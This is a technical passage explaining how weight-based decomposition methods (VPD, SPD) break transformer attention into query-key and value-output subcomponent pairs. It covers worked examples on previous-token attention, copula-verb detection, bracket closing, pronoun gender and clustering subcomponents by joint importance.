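A head's attention depends on how a query at one position matches a key at another. A selector marks individual query and key subcomponents, so even one that predicted every importance correctly would not explain an attention pattern. Explaining why a head attends to a particular word requires multiplying the query subcomponents by the key subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues do this for layer 1 of their language model, the second of its four layers (numbered from zero).

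### Attention scores as a sum over pairs

Before softmax, position i gives position j the score xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K xⱼ. VPD writes both matrices as sums of subcomponents. For one head,

W_Q = Σ_a U_a V_aᵀ and W_K = Σ_b U_b V_bᵀ,

where a runs over the query subcomponents and b over the key subcomponents. Multiplying the two sums gives

W_QᵀW_K = Σ_a Σ_b V_a (U_a · U_b) V_bᵀ,

so the score is

Σ_a Σ_b (V_a · xᵢ)(U_a · U_b)(V_b · xⱼ).

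Each pair of query and key subcomponents contributes a product of three numbers. V_a · xᵢ is the query subcomponent's activation at the position that attends, and V_b · xⱼ is the key subcomponent's activation at the position that may receive attention. Both depend on the input. The third number, U_a · U_b, measures how much the two writing vectors overlap and is fixed after training. The weights therefore determine which kinds of query match which kinds of key, and the input determines which of these queries and keys occur, and where.

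Layer 1 has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs for each head. This is far fewer than the number of entries in the tables that Elhage and colleagues read off their one-layer models, which covered every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. However, the 720 pairs do not cover the whole QK circuit. The live query subcomponents have a combined rank of at most 15, whereas the full query matrix can have a rank of up to 768. The rest of the matrix belongs to dead subcomponents or to VPD's remainder component, so the live pairs adequately describe attention only if those parts don't affect it.

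Because attention uses a softmax, adding s to one position's score multiplies its share of attention, relative to the others, by eˢ, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the shares unchanged. A pair therefore affects attention only if its contribution to the scores varies between positions.

In a single pair, the query activation multiplies all the scores in a row by the same number, so it can sharpen, flatten or (if negative) reverse the pattern, but it can't change which positions have the strongest keys. With a fixed overlap, one pair could make every position attend to commas, but it couldn't make each position attend to the token just before it.

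### An active query that makes no difference

Suppose a query subcomponent has an activation of 2 at the word "is", and its overlap with a key subcomponent is 1.5. The key subcomponent has an activation of 1 on "it" and 0 on other words. If the two earlier words are "it" and "cat", their scores are 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 1.5 × 0 = 0. Ignoring attention from "is" to itself, softmax gives "it" e³/(e³ + 1), or about 0.95, of the attention.

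| Earlier words | Scores | Attention to the first word | Same, with the query ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it", "cat" | 3, 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| "dog", "cat" | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "it", "it" | 3, 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The query subcomponent is equally active in all three rows, but ablating it changes the attention only in the first. In the second row it has no key to match, and in the third it matches both words equally. Its causal importance should therefore be 0 in those two rows. Even in the first row, the subcomponent is important only if the information the head moves affects the output.

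Partial ablations of a query and a key subcomponent have multiplicative effects on the attention score. Halving the query subcomponent alone lowers the score for "it" from 3 to 1.5 and its share of attention to 0.82. Halving the key subcomponent as well lowers the score to 0.75 and the share to 0.68.

Christensen and Smith point out that ablating all of a head's query and key subcomponents makes it spread its attention evenly, because softmax turns equal scores into equal shares. The head is not switched off, so they avoid comparing the size of their decomposition with the results of pruning methods.

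The pronoun experiment shows how this can mislead. With the importances as masks, six subcomponents were enough for the model to predict "her" after "The princess lost". None of the six belongs to a query or key matrix, so every attention score was 0 and each head at "lost" attended equally to all three words. The six subcomponents therefore don't show how the full model directs attention to "princess". The larger selection, trained with adversarial masks, does include a key subcomponent at "princess" in the last layer.

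### How distance enters the overlap

The formula so far ignores word order. Bushnaq and colleagues' model represents order with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate every query and key by an angle that grows with its position in the text. Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the distance between the two positions matters. For a distance of τ tokens, the overlap U_a · U_b becomes

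U_a · R_τ U_b,

where R_τ is a rotation matrix with no learned numbers in it. The overlap still doesn't depend on the words in the text, but it now has a separate value for each distance.

RoPE divides a head's 128 dimensions into 64 planes and rotates them at different speeds. Suppose the writing vectors of the query and key in the example lie in the same plane and point the same way, with an overlap of 1.5 at distance 0. In a plane that turns by half a radian per token, the overlap falls to 0.81 at a distance of two tokens and to −0.62 at four. The attention to "it" would then be 0.83 at two tokens and 0.22 at four, although the activations are the same. In a plane that turns by a hundredth of a radian per token, the overlap would still be about 1.5 at either distance.

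One pair can make every position attend to its predecessor if the pair's overlap is larger at a distance of one than at other distances.

### Static and data-dependent interaction strength

Bushnaq and colleagues use the expansion to define two measures. *Data-dependent interaction strength* is a pair's contribution to one attention score on one input:

D = (V_a · xᵢ)(U_a · R_τ U_b)(V_b · xⱼ).

Adding D over all pairs gives the score. One can therefore remove a pair's contribution, apply softmax again and see how the attention pattern changes. *Static interaction strength* estimates how strongly two subcomponents would interact at a given distance, whatever the text:

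S = (σ_a ‖V_a‖ U_a) · R_τ (σ_b ‖V_b‖ U_b).

Multiplying the overlap by the lengths ‖V_a‖ and ‖V_b‖ corrects for the arbitrary scale of U and V. For example, doubling V_a and halving U_a leaves the subcomponent unchanged but halves the overlap, and the doubled ‖V_a‖ cancels this. The signs σ_a and σ_b are +1 or −1, matching the sign of each subcomponent's average activation on the tokens where it is important. They are needed because a positive overlap raises the score when the two activations have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

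| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| U_a, V_a, U_b, V_b | Weights |
| R_τ | Distance between the two positions |
| σ_a, σ_b | Averages over a dataset |
| V_a · xᵢ, V_b · xⱼ | Current input |

The static measure therefore still depends partly on data, and the researchers admit that they "cheat slightly" by including the signs. Some subcomponents also seem to have unrelated functions for positive and negative activations, so a single sign could be misleading for them. To compare heads, the researchers subtract each head's mean strength and divide by its standard deviation, because every head has its own softmax and only differences within a head affect its attention.

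A high static strength doesn't show that the two subcomponents are ever active in the same text. In their rival method ASPD, Cao and colleagues instead multiply the overlap by an average of how active the two subcomponents are on real text. This lowers the score of pairs that are rarely active, but the score then depends on the dataset as well as the weights.

Activation-based methods can split attention scores in a similar way, because a score is linear in the query and in the key. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* attributes scores to features that can each occupy several dimensions. A VPD subcomponent has only one reading direction and one writing direction, so VPD needs several pairs of query and key subcomponents to represent a match that depends on several dimensions at once.

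### Subcomponents that span several heads

Interpretability research usually treats the attention head as the basic unit, but one head can have several functions, and several heads can share a single function. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that activation-based methods have so far struggled to break such shared functions into parts.

VPD can decompose the weights of all heads in a layer together. In layer 1, each of the six heads uses its own 128 rows of the same query matrix. A query subcomponent has one reading vector for the whole layer, while its writing vector has a separate section for each head. Its activation at a position is therefore the same in every head, but its overlap with a given key can differ between heads.

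Most of the query and key subcomponents in layer 1 have some weight in every head, and none is confined to a single head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this weak evidence that the heads share computations. VPD's training doesn't force a subcomponent's weights to be exactly zero in heads where it isn't needed, so small weights in many heads would be unsurprising even if each function belonged to one head. The interactions between subcomponents are better evidence, and the researchers examine three of them in detail.

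### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model it is head 1 of layer 1, which gives that token about 60 percent of its attention on average. Several other heads in the layer also attend substantially to the previous token.

This behaviour likely comes from two subcomponents that are important on almost every token, query 316 (96.7 percent of tokens) and key 329 (99.8 percent). They have the largest weights of any query and key subcomponents in the layer, and those weights are strongest in head 1 but also substantial in other heads. In several heads, the pair's static interaction strength is highest at short distances and becomes weak or negative further back.

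A key that is active on almost every token can still direct attention, because the rotation makes its contribution to each score depend on distance. If key 329 had the same activation everywhere and there were no rotation, it would add the same amount to every score in a row, and softmax would cancel it out. With rotation, suppose the query-key pair adds 4 to the score of the previous token, 2 to the one before that and nothing to eight older tokens. From these contributions alone, the previous token gets 78 percent of the attention, the one before it gets 11 percent, and the other eight share the remaining 11 percent, whatever the words are.

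The researchers tested this by ablating query subcomponents one at a time and measuring the average attention at each distance. Ablating query 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been strong. Ablating any of the others had no distinguishable effect.

This shows that query 316 is necessary, but ablating it removes its interactions with every key. A second test removed only the interaction between query 316 and key 329 from the attention scores. On the prompts examined, attention to the recent past disappeared from all the heads where it had been moderate or strong. Together, the tests are good evidence that one pair of subcomponents produces this behaviour in several heads.

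They are weaker evidence that the other query subcomponents do little, because an average over all tokens can be small even when a subcomponent changes attention a lot at a few of them.

### Attention to syntax boundaries

Query 316 also interacts with key 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and a few common words such as "the" and "and". Key 119 is important on 16 percent of tokens. Its interaction with query 316 is strongest at longer distances and contributes substantially to the attention that most heads in layer 1 give to earlier full stops, commas and line breaks.

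The range differs from head to head. Head 4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, and heads 0 and 5 to boundaries a few tokens back. Head 2 attends only weakly, and only to very recent boundaries. In head 1, the pair mainly seems to increase a boundary token's attention to itself. Its role in head 3 is unclear. A single pair of query and key subcomponents can produce several attention patterns because their overlap depends on both the head and the distance between tokens.

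The input affects this behaviour almost entirely through the key. Query 316 is active nearly everywhere, so texts differ in where the boundaries are. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) isolates a similar effect using features learned from a model's activations. It splits each query and each key into an average part and a token-specific part, which divides the attention score into four terms. The term that combines the average query with the token-specific key identifies the tokens that a head attends to especially strongly, regardless of the query token.

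The evidence for the boundary behaviour consists of static interaction strengths and attention patterns on individual prompts. It doesn't include an ablation like the one for query 316. The query 316 ablation can't distinguish the two behaviours, because both depend on the same query subcomponent.

They suggest that information about the last boundary helps the model close brackets, continue lists and track whether a word is inside quotation marks. Confirming this would require tracing that information through later layers.

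### Verbs after "it" and "there"

Query 308 is more selective. It is active on most copula verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remains", which link a subject to a description. But it is usually important only when the verb follows "it", "there", "here" or a related word. For example, it is important in "there are simply different drinks" but not in "the challenge is enormous", even though it is strongly active there. It is also usually unimportant after "she", "he" or "they".

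This happened in the worked example, where a query subcomponent made no difference without a matching key. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for keys with a high static interaction strength and found two. Key 218 responds to "it", and key 485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both interact with query 308 mainly in head 3 and less strongly in head 5. Query 308 has negligible weight in the other four heads, so VPD can also find subcomponents concentrated in a few heads.

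The two keys overlap in function. Suppose that on some "it", key 218 adds 2 to the score and key 485 adds 1, while the only competing word has a score of 0. With both keys, "it" gets 0.95 of the attention. Without key 485 it would get 0.88, and without key 218 it would get 0.73. In the real model, key 218 is also the stronger key for "it". On one prompt, key 218 draws attention to the "it" in "make it probable", but key 485 does not.

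Key 485 tends to be important only if a copula verb follows its word. Its importance therefore depends on later text, which the selector has access to.

The researchers call the pair of query 308 and key 218 an "overzealous" detector because a copula verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, even a distant one. The pair formula shows why this can happen. Query 308 detects the kind of verb and key 218 detects the word "it", but neither activation needs to contain information about whether the two are related. Apart from distance, nothing in the product of the two activations distinguishes a related "it" from an unrelated one.

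This behaviour may also explain some of the exceptions to the rule about "she" and "they". If the text contains an earlier "it", query 308 has a key to match even when the subject of the verb is "she". One could test this by removing the earlier "it" and checking whether the importance of query 308 falls.

Of the three behaviours, this one depends most on the input, since both the verb and the earlier word must be present. It is also the best example of the information causal importance provides beyond a subcomponent's activation. The activation of query 308 indicates only that the current word is a copula verb, whereas its causal importance also depends on whether the text contains a suitable key. The pair analysis identifies that key.

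### The toy induction head

Christensen and Smith tested their selector on a two-layer model with one attention head per layer. They knew what attention had to do in this model, which has to predict the token that followed an earlier copy of the final marker. Researchers call a head that continues a repeated pattern in this way an induction head.

The task takes two steps. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to that marker and so receives the information that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to this token and copies its identity. SPD found the expected structure. The table shows the average number of important subcomponents at each kind of position.

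| Matrix | First marker | Token after it | Final marker | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer query | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| First-layer key | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.183 |
| Second-layer query | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Second-layer key | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Each of these matrices used the same single subcomponent throughout, so each layer's attention depends on one pair of query and key subcomponents. This layout matches the two steps exactly.

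Christensen and Smith also concluded that, in the first step, the first-layer key matches each token with the position after it. When they computed the query of the token after the marker without its position information, that token's attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.0941.

The difficulty with this explanation is that a single pair of this kind can't make every position attend to the one before it, as shown above. The model adds position information to its activations instead of rotating queries and keys, so a pair's overlap doesn't change with distance. The pair could make the token after the marker attend to the marker, but a token two places after the marker would also attend to it if the same query subcomponent were active there with the same sign.

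When the importances serve as masks, this does not happen in the decomposition, because the selector turns the query subcomponent off at almost every other token. The original model has no selector, so it must rely on something else. Subcomponents that SPD marks as unimportant might help to match positions, or other tokens may attend to the marker and the second layer may use position to pick the right one.

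The reported results don't show which of these is correct. With the importances as masks, the decomposition's output differed from the original by only 0.0001. The KL divergence from the original attention was 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. The larger first-layer divergence may arise because the training objective covers only the prediction at the final token, so first-layer attention can change freely at positions irrelevant to that prediction.

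If the predictions stayed correct with the first-layer query subcomponent turned on at every position, the selector would not be supplying the position of the answer. SPD's random masks partly test this during training, since they often restore the subcomponent at positions where its importance is 0, but Christensen and Smith don't report how the finished decomposition performs under such masks.

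Cao and colleagues used ASPD to find a related pair in a larger language model, in a head they identify as an induction head. When the word "John" attended to an earlier "went", a query piece for names and a key piece for tokens that follow a name both contributed strongly. Ablating the two pieces suppressed the induction pattern. These descriptions suggest that the pair detects names in general, so other pairs would have to distinguish the word that followed "John" from one that followed another name.

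### Closing an angle bracket

The behaviours in layer 1 also occur together in a longer computation. After the text "< u , v", the target model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. To do this, it has to bring information about the opening bracket forward to "v". Bushnaq and colleagues optimized the importances for this prediction with random and adversarial masks, as they did for the pronoun, and kept 158 subcomponents. Attention in three layers contributes:

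1. In layer 1, the only query subcomponent at "v" is query 316. It meets keys 329 and 119 at the opening bracket and key 329 at the comma. Information about the bracket therefore moves through general attention to recent tokens and syntax boundaries.
2. In layer 2, "v" has two query subcomponents and the opening bracket has four key subcomponents. At least two of the keys are specialized for opening brackets and similar symbols, such as opening quotation marks.
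3. In layer 3, one query subcomponent at "v" and one key subcomponent at "u" produce general attention to recent tokens. This is the same key subcomponent that appears at "princess" in the pronoun example.

Attention in layer 1 appears to help create the query that finds the angle bracket in layer 2. The researchers estimated how strongly each subcomponent influences later ones by multiplying a gradient by the earlier subcomponent's activation and importance. By this measure, both layer-2 queries receive strong input from the output of layer 1's attention. For one of them, this input includes a subcomponent that is active mainly while an angle bracket is still open. Like APD's attributions, these estimates are less reliable when softmax is saturated.

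Ablation gives more direct evidence that the first two layers matter. Removing the attention output subcomponents at "v" lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015 in layer 1 and 0.02 in layer 2. In layer 3, the probability falls only to 0.498 if one subcomponent that behaves like a constant bias is kept.

Of the two large drops, the one from the layer 2 ablation is more informative. The model still predicts a bracket, but the probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075, so the ablation has specifically removed information about which bracket is open. After the layer 1 ablation, the most likely next token is the end-of-text token, with a probability of only 0.056, which could mean that the ablation disrupted the model more generally. Both ablations also remove the information that attention moves, so they don't directly test whether the query-key pairs listed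 above determine where attention goes.

Later, two subcomponents in the neuron layers help the model choose an angle bracket over other closing symbols. Ablating both lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046 and shifts the model towards symbols such as ")".

The type of mask again makes a large difference. After the layer-1 attention outputs were removed from the selection, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1.000 with the importances as masks, as if layer 1 were irrelevant, but fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks. Optimizing the selection without adversarial masks left only 14 subcomponents, and these failed completely when adversarial masks were applied.

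None of the queries seems to require a preceding comma, which suggests that the model might also close the bracket right after "u". The model does make ">" its top prediction there, though with a lower probability of 0.119, so this small prediction from the circuit was correct.

### Pairs and importances together

The importances shorten the list of pairs that need explaining. Between "v" and the opening bracket, layer 1 has 720 live pairs per head, but only two of them consist of selected subcomponents. A pair can also have a large interaction strength without affecting the output, for example when a verb attends to an unrelated "it" and the model doesn't use the retrieved information. The pair formula covers only the attention scores, so it can't be used to identify such cases, whereas the importances depend on the final output.

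The selector assigns importance to individual subcomponents, not to query-key pairs. Query 316 has the same high importance whether it matters because of key 329, key 119 or both. Only the data-dependent interaction strengths can distinguish these cases. When a subcomponent is important on almost every token, its importance also gives little information about a particular text. Attention to the previous token is the clearest example, because the selected subcomponents barely change while the distance-dependent overlap determines where attention goes.

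The pair analysis also reduces the concern that the selector, rather than the network, is performing the computation. The analysis uses the target model's own activations and the fixed subcomponents, so deleting the selector would leave every data-dependent interaction strength unchanged. A misleading set of subcomponents would still give misleading pairs, even though the pairs' contributions would add up to the correct attention scores if the sum included the dead subcomponents and the remainder.

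For a given set of activations, the weights explain how a head computes its attention scores. This answers part of form 2 of the objection, that a sum of weights doesn't explain how the input sets the attention pattern. The activations also need to be explained. In the bracket example, the layer-2 queries at "v" depend on information that layer 1 moved there, so the pairs in one layer are only one step of the explanation.

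## Value and output weights, and grouping components across positions

Value and output weights, which determine what information a head moves, also break down into pairs of subcomponents. The two subcomponents in a pair usually act at different positions, which makes them hard to recognize as parts of one mechanism.

### The OV circuit as a sum over pairs

For one head, the value matrix is W_V = Σ_a U_a V_aᵀ and the output matrix is W_O = Σ_b U_b V_bᵀ, where a runs over the value subcomponents and b over the output subcomponents. Their product, the OV circuit, is

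W_O W_V = Σ_a Σ_b U_b (V_b · U_a) V_aᵀ.

If position i gives position j the attention share A_ij, a pair of subcomponents adds

A_ij (V_a · xⱼ)(V_b · U_a) U_b

to the activations at i. The value subcomponent reads the activations at j, and the output subcomponent writes its vector U_b at i. The overlap V_b · U_a is fixed after training. It doesn't depend on distance either, because RoPE rotates only queries and keys.

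VPD sets masks separately at each position, so a masked run multiplies this term by the value subcomponent's mask at j and the output subcomponent's mask at i. If the value reading is 4, the overlap is 0.5 and the attention share is 0.6, the pair adds 1.2 times U_b at position i with both masks at 1, and 0.3 times U_b with both masks at 0.5.

The same two subcomponents can interact through several heads, and the heads' contributions add up. If the overlap is 0.5 in one head and −0.5 in another, the contributions cancel when both heads give position j the same attention. If the first head gives it 0.6 and the second 0.2, the pair transmits 0.2 times the value reading. The amount a pair transmits can therefore depend on differences between the heads' attention patterns.

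Bushnaq and colleagues write out the sum over pairs for the QK circuit, and the version above follows from the same algebra. They mostly compare whole heads when analyzing the OV circuit, but when they trace circuits, they apply the gradient-based estimates from the bracket example to individual value and output subcomponents.

For this link, the gradient times the value reading is exactly the pair's contribution to the output subcomponent's activation. Changing a value doesn't change the attention pattern in its own layer, so that activation is a linear function of the value reading. For key subcomponents, the same product is only an estimate, because their effect passes through the softmax, which is nonlinear.

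### Value and output subcomponents in layer 1

Layer 1 has many more live value and output subcomponents than query and key subcomponents.

| Matrix | Subcomponents at the start | Alive after training | Share alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 512 | 15 | 3% |
| Key | 512 | 48 | 9% |
| Value | 1,024 | 226 | 22% |
| Output | 1,024 | 97 | 9% |

This gives 21,922 value-output pairs per head, compared with 720 query-key pairs. The larger starting numbers of subcomponents don't explain the difference, since no matrix came close to using all of its own. In this layer, the model seems to move many kinds of information using relatively few rules about where to attend.

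Some value and output subcomponents are easy to describe. Value 42 responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and value 178 to words about position in time, such as "December" and "2002". Output 983 is active in the titles and introductions of texts, particularly scientific papers.

Like the query and key subcomponents, most value and output subcomponents have some weight in every head, which is again only weak evidence that the heads share computations.

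### Whether the heads move the same information

A single query-key pair produces much of the attention to the previous token in several heads of layer 1. To find out whether those heads all copy the same information or each copy something different, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that each head reads from and writes to.

For a head with OV circuit W, the matrix WᵀW describes which directions it reads and how strongly, while WWᵀ does the same for writing. The similarity of two heads is the cosine similarity of these matrices, treated as lists of numbers. In two dimensions, a head that reads only the first coordinate has a similarity of 0 to one that reads only the second, and 0.71 to one that reads both equally. Each direction is also weighted by how much the model's activations vary along it, because overlap in unused directions wouldn't matter.

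Two unrelated heads still overlap by chance. Each head here reads at most 128 of 768 dimensions, and for random matrices of this size the expected similarity without data weighting is

128 / (768 + 128 + 1) ≈ 0.143.

A simulation with 1,000 random pairs gave the same value. For the weighted measure, the researchers simulated a separate baseline, because unrelated heads can overlap more when most activations lie in a few directions.

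Bushnaq and colleagues compared all the heads except head 4, which seems to have little to do with previous-token attention. The heads' reading directions were about as similar as chance would predict or slightly less similar, while their writing directions were at chance or slightly more similar. For head 1, which attends most strongly to the previous token, the overlap in reading directions was near chance with heads 0 and 2 and well below it with the other heads compared. They call the general pattern "very weak".

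The result is stronger evidence that the heads don't copy each other than that they divide the work in an organized way. Six heads with 128 dimensions each could divide all 768 dimensions without overlap, but their similarities would then be 0 rather than near chance. Still, heads that read different directions can together move more information than one head could, and the researchers suggest this as a possible reason the behaviour is spread over several heads.

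They repeated the comparison on tokens where key 119, which responds to punctuation and other syntax boundaries, is important. Again the heads did not read from very similar directions, but they wrote to somewhat more similar ones than random matrices would. The heads do share some of their strongest value subcomponents. For example, value 984, which responds to punctuation and symbols, is among the five most closely aligned with each head. Their overall similarity can still be low because a few shared directions are a small part of the 128 that each head can read.

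### Values that accompany a key

Keys and values both act at the position that receives attention, so one can look for value subcomponents that tend to be important at the same tokens as a given key. For key 119, Bushnaq and colleagues list 17 such subcomponents, plus some with weaker associations. One of these responds to opening brackets and quotation marks, and another predicts line breaks or indentation. The key therefore directs attention to boundaries in general, while the values can carry information about the type of boundary.

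The two keys that match copula verbs with an earlier "it" or "there" are also associated with similar value components. Values 744, 180, 946 and 649 are the most likely to be important when either key is important. Value 448 is likely to be important only with key 485, which responds most strongly to "there". The researchers think these values carry information about both grammar and content.

These associations don't show that a particular key causes a particular value to move. A value subcomponent that is important on 60 percent of all tokens would probably be important on about 60 percent of the tokens where any unrelated key is important. Value 946's association may partly reflect such a high overall frequency, since it also accompanies key 119. Value 448 is more informative because it accompanies one copula key and not the other.

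A selection can include a value subcomponent at a position without including any key subcomponent there. In the bracket example from the previous section, the layer 3 selection does this at the opening bracket, where it keeps value subcomponent 677. Softmax gives every available position some attention, so a head can move a value from a position even if no selected subcomponent specifically draws attention to it.

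### How gender reaches the pronoun

After "The princess lost", the model has to carry information about gender from "princess" to the position of "lost", where it predicts "her". Bushnaq and colleagues traced this information backwards through the larger selection for the prompt, the one trained with adversarial masks:

1. The largest positive contribution to "her" comes from output subcomponent 281 in layer 3, at the position of "lost". Removing it from the full model changes the top prediction to "his".
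2. The strongest influences on output 281 are key 145 and value 676 of the same layer, both at "princess".
3. Value 676 receives its largest input from a neuron-layer subcomponent in layer 0 that responds to female names and words about women, though also to some unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones.
4. That subcomponent gets its largest input from another one in the same neuron layer, which reads the embedding of "princess" directly.

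Key 145 and the query it is used with at "lost" are both important on almost every token. The researchers conclude that the model attends to "princess" through general attention to the previous token. Value 676 and output 281 carry the information about gender.

Invented numbers show how the words can change the result even if the attention doesn't change. Suppose the overlap between the value and output subcomponents is 0.5:

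| Text | Attention from "lost" to the noun | Value reading at the noun | Contribution to the output subcomponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The princess lost" | 0.6 | 4 | 1.2 |
| "The prince lost" | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

In this case, one could freeze the attention pattern and still explain why the two nouns lead to different predictions. The value reading depends on the input through an ordinary linear map given by the weights. The selection also differs, since the subcomponents that carry femaleness are absent from the corresponding selection for "The prince lost".

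The first attention step in the bracket example is similar. Attention to the opening bracket in layer 1 is general, but three of the eight value subcomponents selected there are specialized for angle brackets. In layer 2, by contrast, the query depends on information about the open bracket, so the input affects both where the head attends and what it reads.

The evidence that attention is general in the pronoun example is indirect. A subcomponent can be important on every token but much more active on some than on others, so key 145 might attract more attention to "princess" than to "prince". A direct test would run the princess prompt with layer 3's attention pattern copied from the prince prompt. If the probability of "her" hardly changed, the difference between the two predictions would have to come from what the heads read.

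The trace is also incomplete. A second path, which starts from the verb "lost", makes pronouns more likely, and the full selection contains 150 subcomponents. The researchers report the effect of removing output 281 but not of removing value 676, so the evidence for value 676's role comes only from the attribution estimates.

### Grouping subcomponents by joint importance

Value 676 and output 281 belong to different matrices, so VPD learns them as separate subcomponents. SPD's developers grouped subcomponents into full components by eye. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an algorithm that groups them by how often they are important at the same token position.

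The algorithm first rounds every importance above 0.01 up to 1 and the rest down to 0. A group counts as important wherever at least one of its members is. The cost of a grouping is

Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂k + α rᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is important, and rᵢ is its total rank. This is the description-length argument behind APD's losses again, with log₂k bits to name a group and α bits for each rank-one piece in it, so merging pays off only if two subcomponents are important together often enough.

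Suppose two subcomponents are each important at 100 positions, there are 10,000 groups, and α is 10. The table leaves out the tiny saving from having one fewer group to choose from.

| Positions where both are important | Cost if separate | Cost if merged |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4,658 | 3,662 |
| 50 | 4,658 | 4,993 |
| 0 | 4,658 | 6,658 |

With these numbers, merging lowers the objective if the two coincide at more than about 60 of their 100 positions. A smaller α would allow merging with less overlap, so the size of the components depends on the researchers' choice of α, which they admit they didn't tune carefully.

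The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time to minimize an objective. It usually picks one of the few merges that give the lowest objective value, with some randomness so that an early choice doesn't commit it to a poor solution. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective.

One of the resulting components contains a value subcomponent from layer 1 and two from layer 2. All its members seem to be important mainly on opening angle brackets, so the method can group related subcomponents from different layers. But Bushnaq and colleagues used these groups "only rarely", because they found most subcomponents easy to interpret individually.

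Two training runs might split the same high-rank mechanism into different rank-one pieces. Grouping could also correct for this, and the groups should then agree across runs better than the pieces do. When the researchers matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in a run with a different random seed, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. For grouped components it was 0.32, so grouping removed little of the disagreement. The clustering may be at fault, but the researchers also doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition.

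### How joint importance compares with other measures

Joint importance did well in an informal, undated experiment shared through Goodfire. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compares ten measures for deciding which subcomponents belong together. The first test used 20 decompositions of toy networks whose correct groups were known. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with those groups, and 0 means chance-level agreement.

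| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Joint importance, without rounding | 0.99 |
| Joint importance, rounded at 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Joint importance, rounded at 0.01 | 0.76 |
| K-FAC, based on gradients and activations | 0.25 |
| Fisher cosine, based on effects on the output | −0.01 |

The third row uses the same cutoff as the clustering in the VPD paper, so a higher cutoff, or no cutoff, might improve the paper's groups too.

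Mayner then tested the measures on the decomposed language model, where the correct groups are unknown. Groups based on unrounded joint importance preserved the model's predictions better under masking than groups based on K-FAC or a second gradient-based measure. Deleting them also had a larger effect on particular predictions. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", deleting the selected joint-importance groups lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, compared with less than 2 for either alternative.

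That drop leaves "her" less likely than if the model gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability, which suggests that the deletion damaged more than the choice of pronoun. Across the tests, deleting the joint-importance groups also did more damage to unrelated predictions, possibly because these groups include subcomponents the model needs on almost every token. Such subcomponents are nearly always important at the same time, so joint importance tends to group them whether or not they do the same job.

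Joint importance did no better than chance on 27 artificial decompositions built for another test, while Fisher cosine scored 0.36. The results that favoured joint importance came from toy networks with no attention or token positions, so they cannot show how well it groups the parts of an attention mechanism.

### Query-key pairs that never coincide

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm compares importances only at the same position, so it can miss a query and a key that work together from different positions. In the second layer of Christensen and Smith's toy induction model, for example, the query subcomponent is important only at the final marker, and the key subcomponent only at the token after the first marker. They work together on every input but are never important at the same position, so the algorithm would count no joint importance and would have no basis for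 grouping them.

The copula detector has the same problem, because its query is important at the verb and its keys at an earlier "it" or "there". More generally, comparing importances at the same position tends to split an attention mechanism in two. The key and value act at the position the head reads from, and the query and output act at the position it writes to. In the pronoun example, key 145 and value 676 are important at "princess", while output 281 is important at "lost". Both sides are important at the same position only when that position attends to itself or when other text happens to make them both important there.

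Query 316 and key 329, which direct attention to the previous token, do not have this problem, because both are important on almost every token. But an unrelated subcomponent that was important on almost as many tokens would overlap with them just as much.

Checking whether two subcomponents are important anywhere in the same text would not solve the problem. If each is important on a random 1 percent of tokens, both will be important somewhere in about 99 percent of 512-token texts, even if they never interact. A better measure would count only pairs of positions where the two affect each other.

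Some of the necessary measurements already exist. Bushnaq and colleagues sum the estimated influence of each key and value subcomponent on each output subcomponent over all pairs of earlier and later positions in a dataset. A clustering method could use these totals to connect value 676 with output 281. For queries and keys, the data-dependent interaction strengths from the previous section would work better, because they measure each pair's contribution before the softmax, which can obscure it.

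## What selection leaves unexplained about gates and attention

Query-key pairs explain how a head computes its attention scores from a given set of activations. Neuron layers have no equally simple formula. VPD can mark the subcomponents that an input needs in these layers, but a nonlinear function then combines them, and the list of subcomponents doesn't describe that function. Form 2 of the objection, that a sum of weights doesn't explain how the input sets the gates, therefore still applies to neuron layers.

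### Two subcomponents at one neuron

Suppose subcomponent A reads a number a, subcomponent B reads a number b, and both write to the same ReLU neuron. An "and" neuron has a bias of −1 and outputs ReLU(a + b − 1). A "sum" neuron has no bias and outputs ReLU(a + b).

| Input (a, b) | "And" neuron needs | "And" output | "Sum" neuron needs | "Sum" output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A and B | 1 | A and B | 2 |
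| (1, 0) | neither | 0 | A | 1 |
| (0, 1) | neither | 0 | B | 1 |
| (0, 0) | neither | 0 | neither | 0 |

The selection on (1, 1) is the same for both neurons, although one detects that a and b occur together and the other adds them. In the "and" neuron, the effect of A depends on B. With a = 1, deleting A lowers the output by 1 if b is 1, by 0.5 if b is 0.5, and not at all if b is 0.

One could find the difference by comparing selections across inputs, since the "and" neuron never needs A alone. This is easy with two subcomponents, but each neuron layer in VPD's target model has 3,072 neurons and hundreds of subcomponents that could write to them.

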